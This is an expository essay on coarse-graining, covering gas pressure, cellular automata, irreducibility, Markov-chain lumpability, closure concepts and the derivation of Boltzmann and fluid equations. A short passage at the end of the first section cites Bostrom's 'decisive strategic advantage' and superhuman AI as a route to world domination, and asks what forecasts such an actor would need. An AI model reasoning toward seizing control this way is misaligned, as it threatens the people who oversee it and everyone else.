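# Coarse-Graining and the Predictability of Large-Scale Behavior in Systems Whose Details Cannot Be Predicted

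## Detailed rules, aggregate quantities and what it means to predict them

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a smaller one, using a fixed rule that merges many detailed states into one. Physicists use it to get from atoms to pressures and temperatures, and statisticians use it to get from individual deaths to a death rate. It matters for prediction because in some systems totals and averages over the parts stay regular even though the details cannot be forecast. In other systems, the details that a coarse description drops later affect the large-scale behavior and make the forecast wrong.

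A gas in a closed box is the classic example. In *Molecules*, a public lecture given in 1873, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell said that the molecules of air fly about at roughly seventeen miles a minute. A gas molecule collides with others billions of times a second and changes course each time, so nobody can follow the molecules individually. But the pressure on the walls is only the sum of the molecules' impacts, which come so fast that they feel like one steady push. Doubling the number of molecules in the box doubles the pressure, because each molecule contributes an equal share. Doubling their speed instead quadruples the pressure, because each molecule hits the wall twice as often and twice as hard.

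The same relation also gives the speed of the molecules from the pressure and density of the gas. Maxwell described how the English physicist James Joule calculated the speed of hydrogen molecules from the weight of a cubic centimetre of the gas (0.00008954 grams at the temperature of melting ice and a pressure of one atmosphere). Joule got 1,859 metres per second. In modern notation, p = ρv²/3, where p is the pressure, ρ the density and v the root mean square of the molecular speeds. Joule's speed gives a pressure of about 103,000 pascals, within two percent of the standard atmosphere. The calculation doesn't require the mass or position of any individual molecule.

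The *microscopic state* is the complete description of every part of a system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of each molecule in a gas. An *aggregate* is a quantity computed over many parts, such as a pressure, a death rate or the number of tanks built. A *particular* is a single event, person or place whose outcome is not averaged with others, such as which molecule next strikes a given spot on the wall. *Coarse-graining* is a function P that maps each microscopic state x to a coarse state P(x), with many different x sharing the same P(x). Suppose a box holds 100 labelled molecules and we record only which half each one is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰. If P counts the molecules in the left half, there are only 101 possible coarse states.

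The details that P discards cannot be recovered from P(x). Whether this loss hurts a forecast depends on whether the states that P merges have the same coarse future, a condition that can be stated exactly. It also depends on who is acting on the system. Maxwell wrote that anyone who deals with molecules in bulk must abandon "the strict dynamical method, in which we follow every motion by the calculus". But he also imagined a being that could see and sort single molecules, and so heat one side of a vessel and cool the other without doing any work. Regularities that hold when people can act only on the gas as a whole might not hold when someone can handle individual molecules.

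### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each holding one of a few values, and all the cells update together by one rule that depends only on nearby cells. It is easier to study how much computation a prediction takes in a cellular automaton than in a real gas, because the automaton's starting state can be known exactly and its rule is discrete, while a gas's starting state is never known exactly and its equations are continuous. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible model of biological self-reproduction (Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*).

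The simplest interesting family has a single row, two values (0 and 1), and a rule that looks up a cell's next value from its own present value and those of its two neighbours. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named these the *elementary* cellular automata. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers. Here is the one with the number 110:

| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
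|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This rule turns a single 1 in an endless row of 0s into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, with the pattern growing to the left. The rule's number comes from the bottom line of the table, 01101110, which is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110 when read as a binary number. Each of the eight answers can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255 in this way in *More Cellular Automata*.

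Wolfram ran many automata, elementary and otherwise, from random starting rows and sorted the pictures they produced into four classes. The descriptions below follow *A New Kind of Science* (Wolfram, 2002), and the remarks on prediction come from *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984).

- Class 1: almost every starting row leads to the same uniform final state, so a forecaster does not need to know the start.
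- Class 2: the row settles into separate simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps. A cell's value much later depends only on starting values in a limited region.
- Class 3: the pattern looks largely random, with triangles and other small structures in it. A cell's value depends on more and more of the starting row as time passes.
- Class 4: localized structures move about and interact in complicated ways, and explicit simulation is apparently the only way to find out what they do.

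Class 3 seems to be the most common class among larger rules. In Wolfram's 1984 sample, it accounted for 25 percent of the rules with a three-cell neighbourhood and 73 percent of those with a seven-cell neighbourhood. Class 4 never exceeded 7 percent.

The classes are useful but rather imprecise. Wolfram first drew them by eye from thousands of pictures, and he shows a few borderline rules whose class depends on the definition used. The 1984 paper found no class 4 behavior among the elementary rules, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld treat rule 110 as class 4, probably because the 1984 paper concentrated on rules that treat left and right alike, and rule 110 does not. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the assignment of rules to classes somewhat subjective, and they know of no scheme that everyone accepts.

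### Irreducible, undecidable, chaotic

Under rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Every block of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end per step, so a block of 1,000 disappears at step 500. We can find this by dividing 1,000 by two, without running the automaton. A process with a shortcut like this is computationally reducible.

*Computational irreducibility* is Wolfram's term for the opposite case, in which no computation much shorter than the process itself can find its outcome. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) explains that the work of finding a cell's value after t steps grows only with the number of digits in t for a simple repetitive rule, but with t itself for an irreducible one. For a million steps, the repetitive rule requires reading a seven-digit number, while the irreducible rule requires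 about a million updates.

The main argument that such processes exist relies on universal computation. An automaton is universal if, given a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. If some device could systematically outrun a universal automaton, the automaton could emulate that device and so outrun itself, which is impossible. This argument, which Wolfram sets out in the 2002 book, rules out a shortcut that works for every starting row. It does not show that any particular starting row lacks one, and it establishes little about rules that nobody has proved universal.

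Whether a rule has been proven computationally irreducible depends on the definition of irreducibility. Rule 110 is universal, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) called it the only elementary rule proven irreducible. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye considered the usual notion too loose and proposed a stricter one, which requires any computation of the nth state to follow the same path as the simulation. They proved that no computation of the nth state can then be faster than the simulation. Under a formal definition of this type, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still lists rule 110 as a candidate awaiting rigorous proof. The irreducibility of class 3 automata is only conjectured. Wolfram guessed in 1984 that a simple algorithm might compute the value of a class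 3 cell from the starting row, but a year later he expected most class 3 automata to be irreducible.

Undecidability is a related idea that applies to classes of yes-or-no questions. Such a class is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all its questions correctly. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. For automata, one can ask whether a pattern will ever die out. Wolfram follows four starting patterns of one automaton. One dies after 36 steps and another after 1,017. After ten million steps, the other two were 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide and still growing, and nobody could tell from that what would finally happen to them. *A Note on Culik-Yu Classes* (Sutner, 1989) shows that sorting rules into classes can also be undecidable. In a formal version of Wolfram's scheme, membership in each of the first three classes is undecidable.

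A question can be undecidable only if it involves something infinite. The state after a million steps is never undecidable, because one can always run the million steps. An automaton with N two-valued cells has only 2^N states and must eventually repeat one, so its long-term behavior is always computable in principle. With 300 cells, the first repeat could take more than 10⁹⁰ steps. The practical obstacle for finite systems is the amount of computation required, which is what irreducibility is about.

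Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences in the starting state of a deterministic system, and it limits forecasts made from imprecise measurements. Irreducibility remains an obstacle even when the data are exact. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, separates the two with a pair of examples. In one, the state is an infinite string of digits, and each step shifts the string by one place. Two strings that agree for the first hundred digits become completely different after about a hundred steps, so the system is chaotic, and a forecast t steps ahead needs about t digits of starting data. Given those digits, however, the forecast is trivial, because it only requires looking up the digit t places along.

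Moore's other example also shifts a string, but at each step it first rewrites a few digits near the centre, and those digits determine which way the string moves. This change lets the system imitate any Turing machine, the idealized computer of computation theory. Whether the system ever enters a given region is then undecidable, even if the starting point is known exactly. Nearby starting points typically drift apart more slowly than exponentially, so the system need not be chaotic in the usual sense. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing among a finite set of curved mirrors could behave this way. He conceded that his systems were somewhat contrived, but he thought similar complexity was plausible in the motion of three bodies under gravity. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), physicists have since found undecidability in collections of quantum particles and in classical systems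 such as swirling ocean currents.

Moore's result also shows that averaging does not guarantee predictability when the details are unpredictable. Long-run statistics are easy to calculate for the plain digit shift, but no general method can compute even long-run averages for the rewriting system. The average over any finite stretch can still be calculated by running the system.

Coarse-grained prediction often works even when a system's details cannot be predicted. Wolfram's 1985 paper lists gases of hard spheres with obstacles among the systems in which one can build a universal computer. The motion of such a gas is in general irreducible, but we can still calculate the pressure of an ordinary gas. Irreducibility concerns the exact microscopic state and leaves open whether a coarser description can be predicted faster than the system evolves. As Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in 2004, physics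 usually needs only coarse-grained or statistical information, not infinite precision, so irreducibility need not prevent useful predictions.

### Three things a forecast can be about

Maxwell compared calm air to a swarm of bees, in which each bee flies furiously in one direction and then another while the swarm as a whole stays still or drifts slowly. If someone throws flour that whitens only the bees in the lower half, he added, more and more white bees will appear in the upper half until they are spread evenly through the swarm.

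A forecaster could try to predict how an aggregate changes over time, here the share of white bees that are in the upper half, which starts at zero and climbs to about one half. For a large swarm the prediction is a definite curve, and one afternoon's observation can show it to be wrong.

With 20 white bees the curve is no longer sharp, so it is natural to predict a probability distribution over outcomes. If the bees move independently, then once they have mixed, the most likely count in the upper half is 10, but that exact count occurs only about 18 percent of the time. The count falls between 6 and 14 about 96 percent of the time. Testing this forecast well takes many swarms, or many looks at one swarm, because a single count is weak evidence about a distribution.

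A forecast can also concern an individual, such as whether a particular bee will be in the upper half at noon. A forecaster who knows the exact distribution can still only give even odds. Mathematical work on chaos mostly abandoned this kind of question long ago. Hoyrup (2009) notes in *Dynamical systems* that the theory concentrates on overall long-run behavior because long-range prediction of single trajectories is generally impossible.

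The same number can be an aggregate for one purpose and a detail for another. A vote share summarizes millions of choices, and a poll that predicts it to within one percentage point is a good poll. But if the result is 50.1 to 49.9 percent, that accuracy is too low for someone who only needs to know who will take office.

An actor with a goal needs a forecast of whatever the goal depends on. A government that means to out-build a rival in tanks needs to forecast how both countries' tank totals will change over time. An insurer with thousands of similar policies needs the distribution of claims, and a conspirator who needs one guard to be asleep on one night must predict that single event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead great enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination, and superhuman AI is the most discussed route to it.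 Would such an actor need to forecast the paths of a few totals, have good odds across many separate attempts, or correctly predict a handful of single events?

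## When an aggregate follows a law of its own

A forecast made from a coarse state alone can be right only if all the microscopic states that share it have the same coarse future. Let F be the rule that carries a microscopic state x one step forward in time. The aggregate follows a *closed law* if there is a rule G, acting only on coarse states, such that

P(F(x)) = G(P(x)) for every microscopic state x.

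On the left-hand side we run the detailed system for one step and then coarse-grain the result with P. On the right-hand side we coarse-grain first and then apply G. If the two always agree, coarse-graining and time evolution *commute*. Agreement over one step implies agreement over any number of steps, because each step of the detailed system ends in another state for which the equation holds. A forecaster can then discard the detail at the start and predict the aggregate with G alone.

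Two states with the same P(x) but different values of P(F(x)) rule out a closed law, since G would have to map one input to two outputs. For example, under rule 128, every block of 1s loses one cell at each end. Let P count the 1s in the row. A single block of 1,000 ones becomes 998 ones, but 1,000 isolated ones all vanish. Both rows start with the same count, so the present count alone does not determine the next one. This is a *closure failure*, meaning that the aggregate's future depends on detail the coarse description omits, in this case how the 1s are spaced.

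Rule 150 adds up a cell and its two neighbours and writes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. On a ring of cells, each cell enters exactly three of these sums, so the row's parity, meaning whether it holds an odd or even number of 1s, never changes. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this parity as an example of a quantity with a law of its own. The pattern under rule 150 looks random, but counting the 1s at the start is enough to forecast its parity a million steps ahead.

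A coarse description can satisfy the equation and still not be useful. If P merges no states, G is just F and the description saves no work. If P merges all states into one, the law is trivially true and predicts nothing. Even between these extremes, G might be as hard as F to predict without simulating every step, which is why Israeli and Goldenfeld, who searched cellular automata for rules G of this kind, also asked how complicated the coarse rules were.

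### Merging the states of a chance process

A *Markov chain* is a system that jumps at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. None of its states has a definite future, so merged states need to share probabilities instead. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition in the early 1960s, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it. Write p(y|x) for the probability that a chain now in state x will be in state y at the next step, and sort the states into blocks B₁, B₂ and so on. The merged chain is a Markov chain with its own fixed probabilities, whatever the starting distribution, if and only if for every pair of blocks Bᵢ and Bⱼ

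the sum of p(y|x) over all y in Bⱼ is the same for every x in Bᵢ.

In words, all the states in a block must have the same total chance of moving to any given block. Mathematicians call a chain with this property *strongly lumpable*. Kemeny and Snell's example was the weather in the Land of Oz, where rainy days and snowy days are each followed by a nice day a quarter of the time. Rain and snow can therefore be merged into "bad" weather without making forecasts of nice days less accurate.

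Now take a chain with three states, A, B1 and B2, and merge B1 and B2 into a single state B.

| Present state | Chance of A next | Chance of B1 next | Chance of B2 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The system moves from B to A with probability 0.3, whether it is in B1 or B2, and from A to B with probability 0.6. These two probabilities fully specify the law of the merged chain. They imply, for example, that the system spends a third of its time in A in the long run.

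Suppose instead that a system in B2 moves to A with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.9. Let w be the probability that the system is in B1, given that it is in B. The chance of moving to A is now 0.3w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.2w, which ranges from 10 to 30 percent depending on w. A system that has just arrived from A is equally likely to be in B1 or B2, so its chance of moving back is 20 percent. If it is still in B ten steps later, it is probably in B2, because it would most likely have left by then if it had started in B1. In that case w has fallen to about 0.07 and the chance of moving to A to 11.5 percent.

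Someone who records only A and B and estimates a single probability of leaving B would get 15 percent in the long run. That figure is right on average, but too low when the system has just entered B and too high when it has been there a long time. Counting how long the system has been in B would help, but no record of As and Bs ever gives as good a forecast as seeing B1 and B2 directly.

Most ways of merging states fail this way. Rosas and colleagues call lumpability the exception, and *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that some chains have no lumpable groupings except the two trivial ones. The condition requires exact equality between sums of probabilities, and numbers picked at random almost never satisfy it. Finding the groupings that work is also hard, because ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty states in about 52 trillion. In *A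 dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007), Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup said that the number of possible groupings makes the definition useless as a search method even for moderately sized chains, and they proposed a test based on the eigenvectors of the table of probabilities instead.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

Kemeny and Snell's condition requires that the aggregate's present state be enough to forecast its future. Rosas and colleagues relaxed this by allowing forecasts to use the aggregate's whole history. They also distinguished several senses in which an aggregate Z, computed from a microscopic process X, can be self-contained.

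Z has *informational closure* if knowing the microscopic history adds nothing to a forecast of Z beyond what Z's own history already gives. In symbols,

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Consider four states that follow each other in a fixed cycle, a to b to c to d and back to a. Merge a and b into A, and c and d into B, so that an observer sees AABBAABB and so on. The commuting equation fails, because a leads to A and b leads to B. But the last two letters identify the microscopic state exactly, so the observer's forecasts are perfect and Z is informationally closed. In the three-state chain with unequal exits, by contrast, the history of As and Bs never fully reveals the hidden state.

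Microscopic histories can be grouped together when they give the same forecast of Z, and histories of Z itself can be grouped in the same way. Z is *causally closed* if the two groupings match one to one, so that every microscopic difference relevant to Z's future is already visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to informational closure, although it sounds stronger. Both conditions are defined by forecasts, so causal closure does not by itself establish cause and effect.

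Grouping histories that give the same forecast also produces the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible, which we call its best model. It consists of the groups and the probabilities of moving between them. Z has *computational closure* if its best model is a coarse-graining of the best model of X. In that case, we get the same result whether we model the detailed system and then simplify the model, or simplify the data and then model those. This is the commuting condition applied to models instead of states.

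For aggregates computed from the present microscopic state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the converse is false. Rosas and colleagues show this with a four-state chain, grouping states 1 and 2 as A and 3 and 4 as B. States 1 and 3 are always followed by 1 or 2, with equal chances, and states 2 and 4 by 3 or 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin, and the best model built from the letters alone is a fair coin. That model is also a valid coarse-graining of the full model, so the letters are computationally closed. They are not informationally closed, because someone who sees the numbers knows the next letter for certain. The chain is only *weakly* lumpable, meaning that the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution but not for all of them.

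The theory is much easier to apply to models than to measurements. Rosas and colleagues draw nearly all their case studies from systems whose rules are known in advance, and they say that estimating the necessary groupings from data on large systems remains difficult.

### Symmetry

Exact closure requires a coincidence among probabilities, and one common reason it occurs is that the parts are interchangeable. In the Ehrenfest model, a standard simplified picture of gas spreading through a box, N labelled molecules are divided between two halves of the box, and at each step one molecule chosen at random changes sides. If m molecules are on the left, the chance that the next move takes one away from the left is m/N, whichever molecules they are. The count is therefore strongly lumpable. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, derives from this that the expected difference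 between m and N/2 is multiplied by exactly 1 − 2/N at every step. With 100 molecules that all start on the left, the expected count is about 68 after 50 steps and 51 after 200.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, December 2025) turns this observation into a general theorem. The theorem concerns relabellings g of a Markov chain's states that leave all the transition probabilities unchanged, so that p(g·y|g·x) = p(y|x). If we group states into blocks, putting two states together whenever such a relabelling turns one into the other, the process on the blocks is informationally closed. This is because g only shuffles the members of each block among themselves. If g turns x into x′, it therefore matches every transition from x into a block with an equally likely transition from x′ into the same block. So x and x′ have the same total probability of moving into that block,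 which is Kemeny and Snell's condition.

A system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed levels, because grouping its states by only some of the symmetries gives a finer level that is also closed. Rosas tested this on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose units settle into whichever stored pattern their starting state most resembles. He trained networks of 400 units on the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Coarse variables that ignored orientation, or only part of it, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of states did. The experiment confirms the theorem in a network built to have the symmetries, but it cannot show how many natural systems have them.

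Tracking only the aggregate can take far less computation. Rosas estimates that tracking 40 Ehrenfest molecules from noisy readings, with a probability for every arrangement, would take a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second about fourteen days per update, and that 50 molecules would take about forty thousand years. With a probability for every count instead, an update takes a few femtoseconds. The estimate of the count is somewhat less informed, because the coarse method adds up the readings and does not record which molecule each came from.

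Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. Chakraborty gives a four-state chain in which no relabelling of the states preserves the transition probabilities, but the states still merge into two blocks because every state has a 0.5 chance of changing block. He chose the numbers to make the sums equal, so the example doesn't suggest that such cases are common. Interchangeability is a demanding assumption outside physics. Rosas and colleagues describe a model of refugees moving between locations in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each place is enough to predict later numbers. Everyone at a place has the same chance of leaving and the same chances of going to each neighbouring place. If some people were more likely to go to a particular camp because they had relatives there, the totals would no longer be enough.

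### Memory and noise

When closure fails, the dropped detail still affects the aggregate, and in the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out the form that this takes. A small example has all the ingredients. Let A be the aggregate we track and H a hidden variable that we want to drop, with

dA/dt = −aA + bH and dH/dt = cA − kH.

The constant k is the rate at which H decays if left alone. We can solve for H and put the solution back into the equation for A, which gives

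dA/dt = −aA(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) A(s) ds + b e^(−kt) H(0).

The equation is still exact, but H now appears only through its starting value. The term −aA(t) depends only on the present value of A. The integral is a *memory* term that sums all the past values A(s), with weights that decay at the rate k. The last term comes from the unknown starting value of H. A forecaster who sees only A has to treat this term as noise, even though the system is deterministic.

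Mori and Zwanzig did the same for general systems, using projection operators to split each rate of change into a part that depends only on the tracked variables and a remainder. The remainder becomes a memory integral and a fluctuating force. *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2018) emphasizes that the resulting equation is not yet a closed law, because the force still depends on the details that were dropped. The equation is approximately closed if a random process with similar statistics can replace the force. The weights in the memory integral can also be hard to obtain, and *On the Asymptotic Behavior of the Kernel Function* (2017) notes that little is known about their mathematical properties in general.

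How much this matters depends mostly on how quickly the memory fades. If k is 100 per hour, a value of A from six minutes ago has a weight of e⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 22,000. The integral is then very nearly A(t)/k, and the equation reduces to dA/dt = −(a − bc/k)A, a closed law in which the hidden variable only changes a coefficient. Gases behave roughly this way, because collisions scramble the molecules' velocities within billionths of a second while the pressure changes slowly. If k is small, old values still matter, and a forecaster needs a long record of A. Turbulent fluids have eddies of all sizes, so there is no clean gap between fast detail and slow aggregate.

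The altered three-state chain has the same sort of memory, because the time already spent in B gives information about the hidden state. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, argues that such dependence on the past is typical of biological, cognitive and social systems, and that it can make their behavior computationally intractable. He presents this as a general view, not a measured result, but it seems plausible for any population whose members differ in lasting ways, because the people who leave a group early are usually not a random sample of it.

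### Watching and intervening

All the conditions so far describe a system that runs undisturbed. A forecaster who wants to intervene also needs to know whether the law will still hold afterwards, and even a perfect record of past forecasts does not settle that. In the fair-coin chain, for example, the letters A and B each come up half the time, without any pattern. Suppose someone replaces state 2 with state 1 whenever it occurs. Both states count as A, so the swap changes no letter directly. But state 1 is always followed by A, so once the chain is in A it never leaves.

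Strong lumpability protects against this kind of interference. If B1 and B2 both move to A with probability 0.3, swapping them any number of times does not affect the sequence of As and Bs. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, holding the system in B2 halves its chance of moving to A just after it enters B. The Ehrenfest count is also protected, because choosing which molecules go on each side gives no more control over its future than setting the number on each side.

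No form of closure guarantees that an aggregate's law will still hold if the rules of the system itself change. If Maxwell's sorting being controls a door between the halves of the Ehrenfest box and lets molecules pass only from right to left, the count on the left rises until every molecule is there. The count still follows a closed law, since the chance of a rise depends only on how many molecules remain on the right, but the rule G is different, and no amount of data from the box without the being would have revealed the new rule.

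Rosas and colleagues attach a similar condition to causal closure, which supports conclusions about interventions only if X describes the system fully or, equivalently, if the probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise, causal closure shows only that one thing helps to predict another. For example, a falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In economics, this problem is called the Lucas critique, and it arises because people change their behavior when a government changes its policy.

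## Statistical mechanics: why averages over many particles are reliable

A litre of air does not meet the exact condition for a closed law, because two arrangements of its molecules can have the same density, flow and temperature everywhere and still develop differently. In practice this difference is almost never noticeable. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behavior of bulk matter from its particles, explains why. The explanation depends partly on how sums over many particles behave and partly on which quantities collisions can change.

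### Sums of independent parts

Let S = X₁ + … + X_N be a sum of N independent quantities, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of S is Nμ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of S is Nσ² and its standard deviation is σ√N. Relative to the mean, the typical fluctuation is

σ√N / (Nμ) = (σ/μ) × 1/√N.

The total over N parts grows in proportion to N, but its fluctuations grow only in proportion to √N, because the parts that come out high partly cancel the parts that come out low.

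A one-litre bottle of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Each molecule adds 1 or 0 to the count in the left half with equal chance, so μ and σ are both ½, and the relative fluctuation of the count is 1/√N, or about 6 parts in 10¹². The left half holds 1.25 × 10²² molecules, give or take 8 × 10¹⁰. The chance that this number is off by even one part in a billion is below 1 in 10^5,400. The relative fluctuation is much larger when N is small. It is 22 percent for Maxwell's swarm with 20 white bees, and about 20 percent for a cube of air ten nanometres on a side, which holds about 25 molecules on average.

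The derivation uses independence only to add the variances. If the parts depend on each other, the variance of the sum becomes Nσ²(1 + k), where k is the sum of one part's correlations with all the others. If each molecule influences only its near neighbours, k stays the same as N grows, so the relative fluctuations still shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as if there were N/(1 + k) independent parts. If air molecules moved in rigid clusters of 100, k would be 99 and the fluctuations would be ten times as large, but still only 6 parts in 10¹¹.

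The cancellation fails when every part is correlated with every other part. With a common correlation r between all pairs, k is (N − 1)r, and the relative fluctuation levels off at (σ/μ)√r as N grows. Consider an insurer with 10,000 similar houses. If the losses are independent, the relative uncertainty of the total is 1 percent of that for one house. If r is 0.01, perhaps because many of the houses stand on the same river, it is about 10 percent, and insuring a million houses doesn't bring it below 10 percent. The rule also needs a finite σ, which some heavy-tailed quantities lack.

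### Typical states

The 1/√N rule describes a gas at one moment. A forecast also requires that the present aggregate determine the later one. *Typicality* is the claim that almost all microscopic states compatible with a given aggregate lead to the same later aggregate, up to tiny fluctuations. This is weaker than the commuting equation, which must hold for every state.

Some arrangements of molecules do not behave as the averages predict. In 1876 the physicist Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann's theory of gases because Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If a gas that starts in the left half of a box spreads through the whole box, and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the molecules retrace their paths and return to the left half. Just after the reversal, the gas has the same density and temperature as a gas that will stay spread out.

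The motion of colliding spheres preserves volume in the space of all positions and velocities, so the states that will have every molecule in the left half one second from now occupy exactly the same volume as the states that have every molecule there now. For a dilute gas of N molecules, that volume is a fraction 1/2^N of the total, or about 1 in 10 to the power 7.5 × 10²¹ for the molecules in one litre.

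The American mathematician Oscar Lanford proved a version of typicality for moving gases in 1975. As Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026), he drew the starting state at random and considered the fraction of spheres with any given range of positions and velocities. He showed that the chance of this fraction differing noticeably from the value predicted by a deterministic, irreversible equation goes to zero as the number of spheres grows. This removes the contradiction that Loschmidt saw, because the equation describes almost all starting states, not every one. Bodineau and colleagues interpret the irreversibility as a gradual loss of microscopic detail. A reversed gas still contains that detail as precise correlations between molecules that are about to collide, which a random start almost never produces.

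Predictions based on typicality can fail if someone chooses the microscopic state. They are safe for air, because nobody can reverse 10²² velocities, but less safe for a system with a few hundred parts that an opponent can arrange one by one.

### Conserved quantities

Most aggregate quantities of a gas are not worth forecasting because collisions quickly return them to equilibrium. If the molecules move faster from left to right than up and down, a few collisions per molecule scatter their directions and remove the imbalance. Each molecule collides about once per nanosecond or more often. Colliding molecules can exchange momentum and energy, but the total mass, momentum and energy stay the same. The amount of a conserved quantity in a region can therefore change only when some of it crosses the boundary, which takes longer for a larger region. Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to cross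 ten centimetres of air, during which each molecule collides at least 300,000 times. Friction takes minutes to spread momentum over the same distance.

In a gas of hard spheres there are exactly five such quantities. Bodineau and colleagues recall the standard result that collisions leave the total of a function φ(v) of molecular velocity unchanged, whatever the state of the gas, only if φ is a combination of 1, the three components of v, and |v|². These correspond to mass, momentum and energy. Each has a conservation law, which for momentum reads

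∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·Π = 0,

where ρ is the density, u the flow velocity and Π the rate at which molecules carry momentum from place to place. This equation is not yet closed, since Π depends on the full distribution of molecular velocities.

Fast collisions close the equations by driving the particle velocities at each place toward the Maxwell distribution, a bell-shaped curve determined by the density, the flow velocity and the temperature T. Π then depends only on those quantities, so the present values of the five slow variables determine how they evolve. This gives the Euler equations for a fluid without friction. Small departures from the bell shape add viscosity and heat conduction, which gives the Navier–Stokes equations. The same separation of time scales, between fast collisions and slow variables, makes the memory term in the Mori–Zwanzig equation fade quickly. Turbulent flows can still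 be hard to forecast with closed equations, because the details of their eddies matter.

### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

The argument so far is a physicist's, and mathematicians took much longer to turn it into a proof. The German mathematician David Hilbert included the problem in his published list of unsolved problems in 1900. He asked for the limiting processes "which lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", and pointed to the work of the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann as the starting point.

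In 1872 Boltzmann had proposed an equation for f(t, x, v), the density of molecules at place x with velocity v at time t:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁.

The left side describes free flight. On the right, the term f f₁ represents collisions that knock molecules out of velocity v, and f′f₁′ represents collisions that knock them into it. The factor with ω, the direction of contact, accounts for how often spheres meet at that angle, and the subscript + excludes pairs moving apart.

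Multiplying f by f₁ gives the right number of collisions only if two molecules about to collide are statistically independent, an assumption called *molecular chaos*. Without it, the equation for f involves the joint distribution of pairs, the equation for pairs involves triples, and so on, which means none of these equations can be solved on its own. Proving Boltzmann's equation therefore requires proving that the molecules' initial independence persists through the collisions.

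In 1958, Harold Grad identified the limit that makes this possible. The number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero, while Nε² stays equal to a constant α, the collision rate. The spheres keep colliding, but the share of space they fill, roughly Nε³ = αε, goes to zero. Lanford's proof used this limit, but it worked only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions, well under a nanosecond in ordinary air, because his series over possible collision histories diverges after that.

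Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed the time limit. They proved that for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a sufficiently regular solution, the joint distribution of any s spheres, for s up to |log ε|, stays within a small power of ε of the product of s copies of that solution.

The proof divides time into short layers. At the end of each layer, it treats most spheres as independent and keeps the full collision history only for the few whose pasts are linked. The problematic links come from recollisions, in which spheres that have already met, directly or through a chain of others, meet again. A recollision requires a sphere to hit a tiny target from far away, so its probability is a small power of ε. But the number of possible histories grows with the number of recollisions, so one small factor per history is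 not enough. The main step is an algorithm that cuts each history into pieces of one or two collisions and extracts a power of ε for each recollision. The number of histories grows only by a power of |log ε| per recollision, so the total correction vanishes as ε goes to zero.

That proof was for spheres in open space, where a finite group eventually flies apart and stops colliding. In a box, there is no upper bound on how often the same few spheres can collide. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) uses a new algorithm to extend the proof to a box whose opposite sides connect. It then lets the collision rate α grow and combines the extended theorem with existing results on the step from Boltzmann's equation to fluids. Near equilibrium, the averages over the spheres converge in probability to a solution of the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity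 and heat conduction. From another class of starting states, they converge to a solution of the compressible Euler equations.

The assumptions limit what the theorems establish about real matter:

- The particles are identical hard spheres that interact only on contact and lose no energy.
- The starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent.
- The fluid equations have a smooth solution over the period in question, which excludes shock waves.
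- The gas is dilute, and α must stay far below √(log|log ε|).

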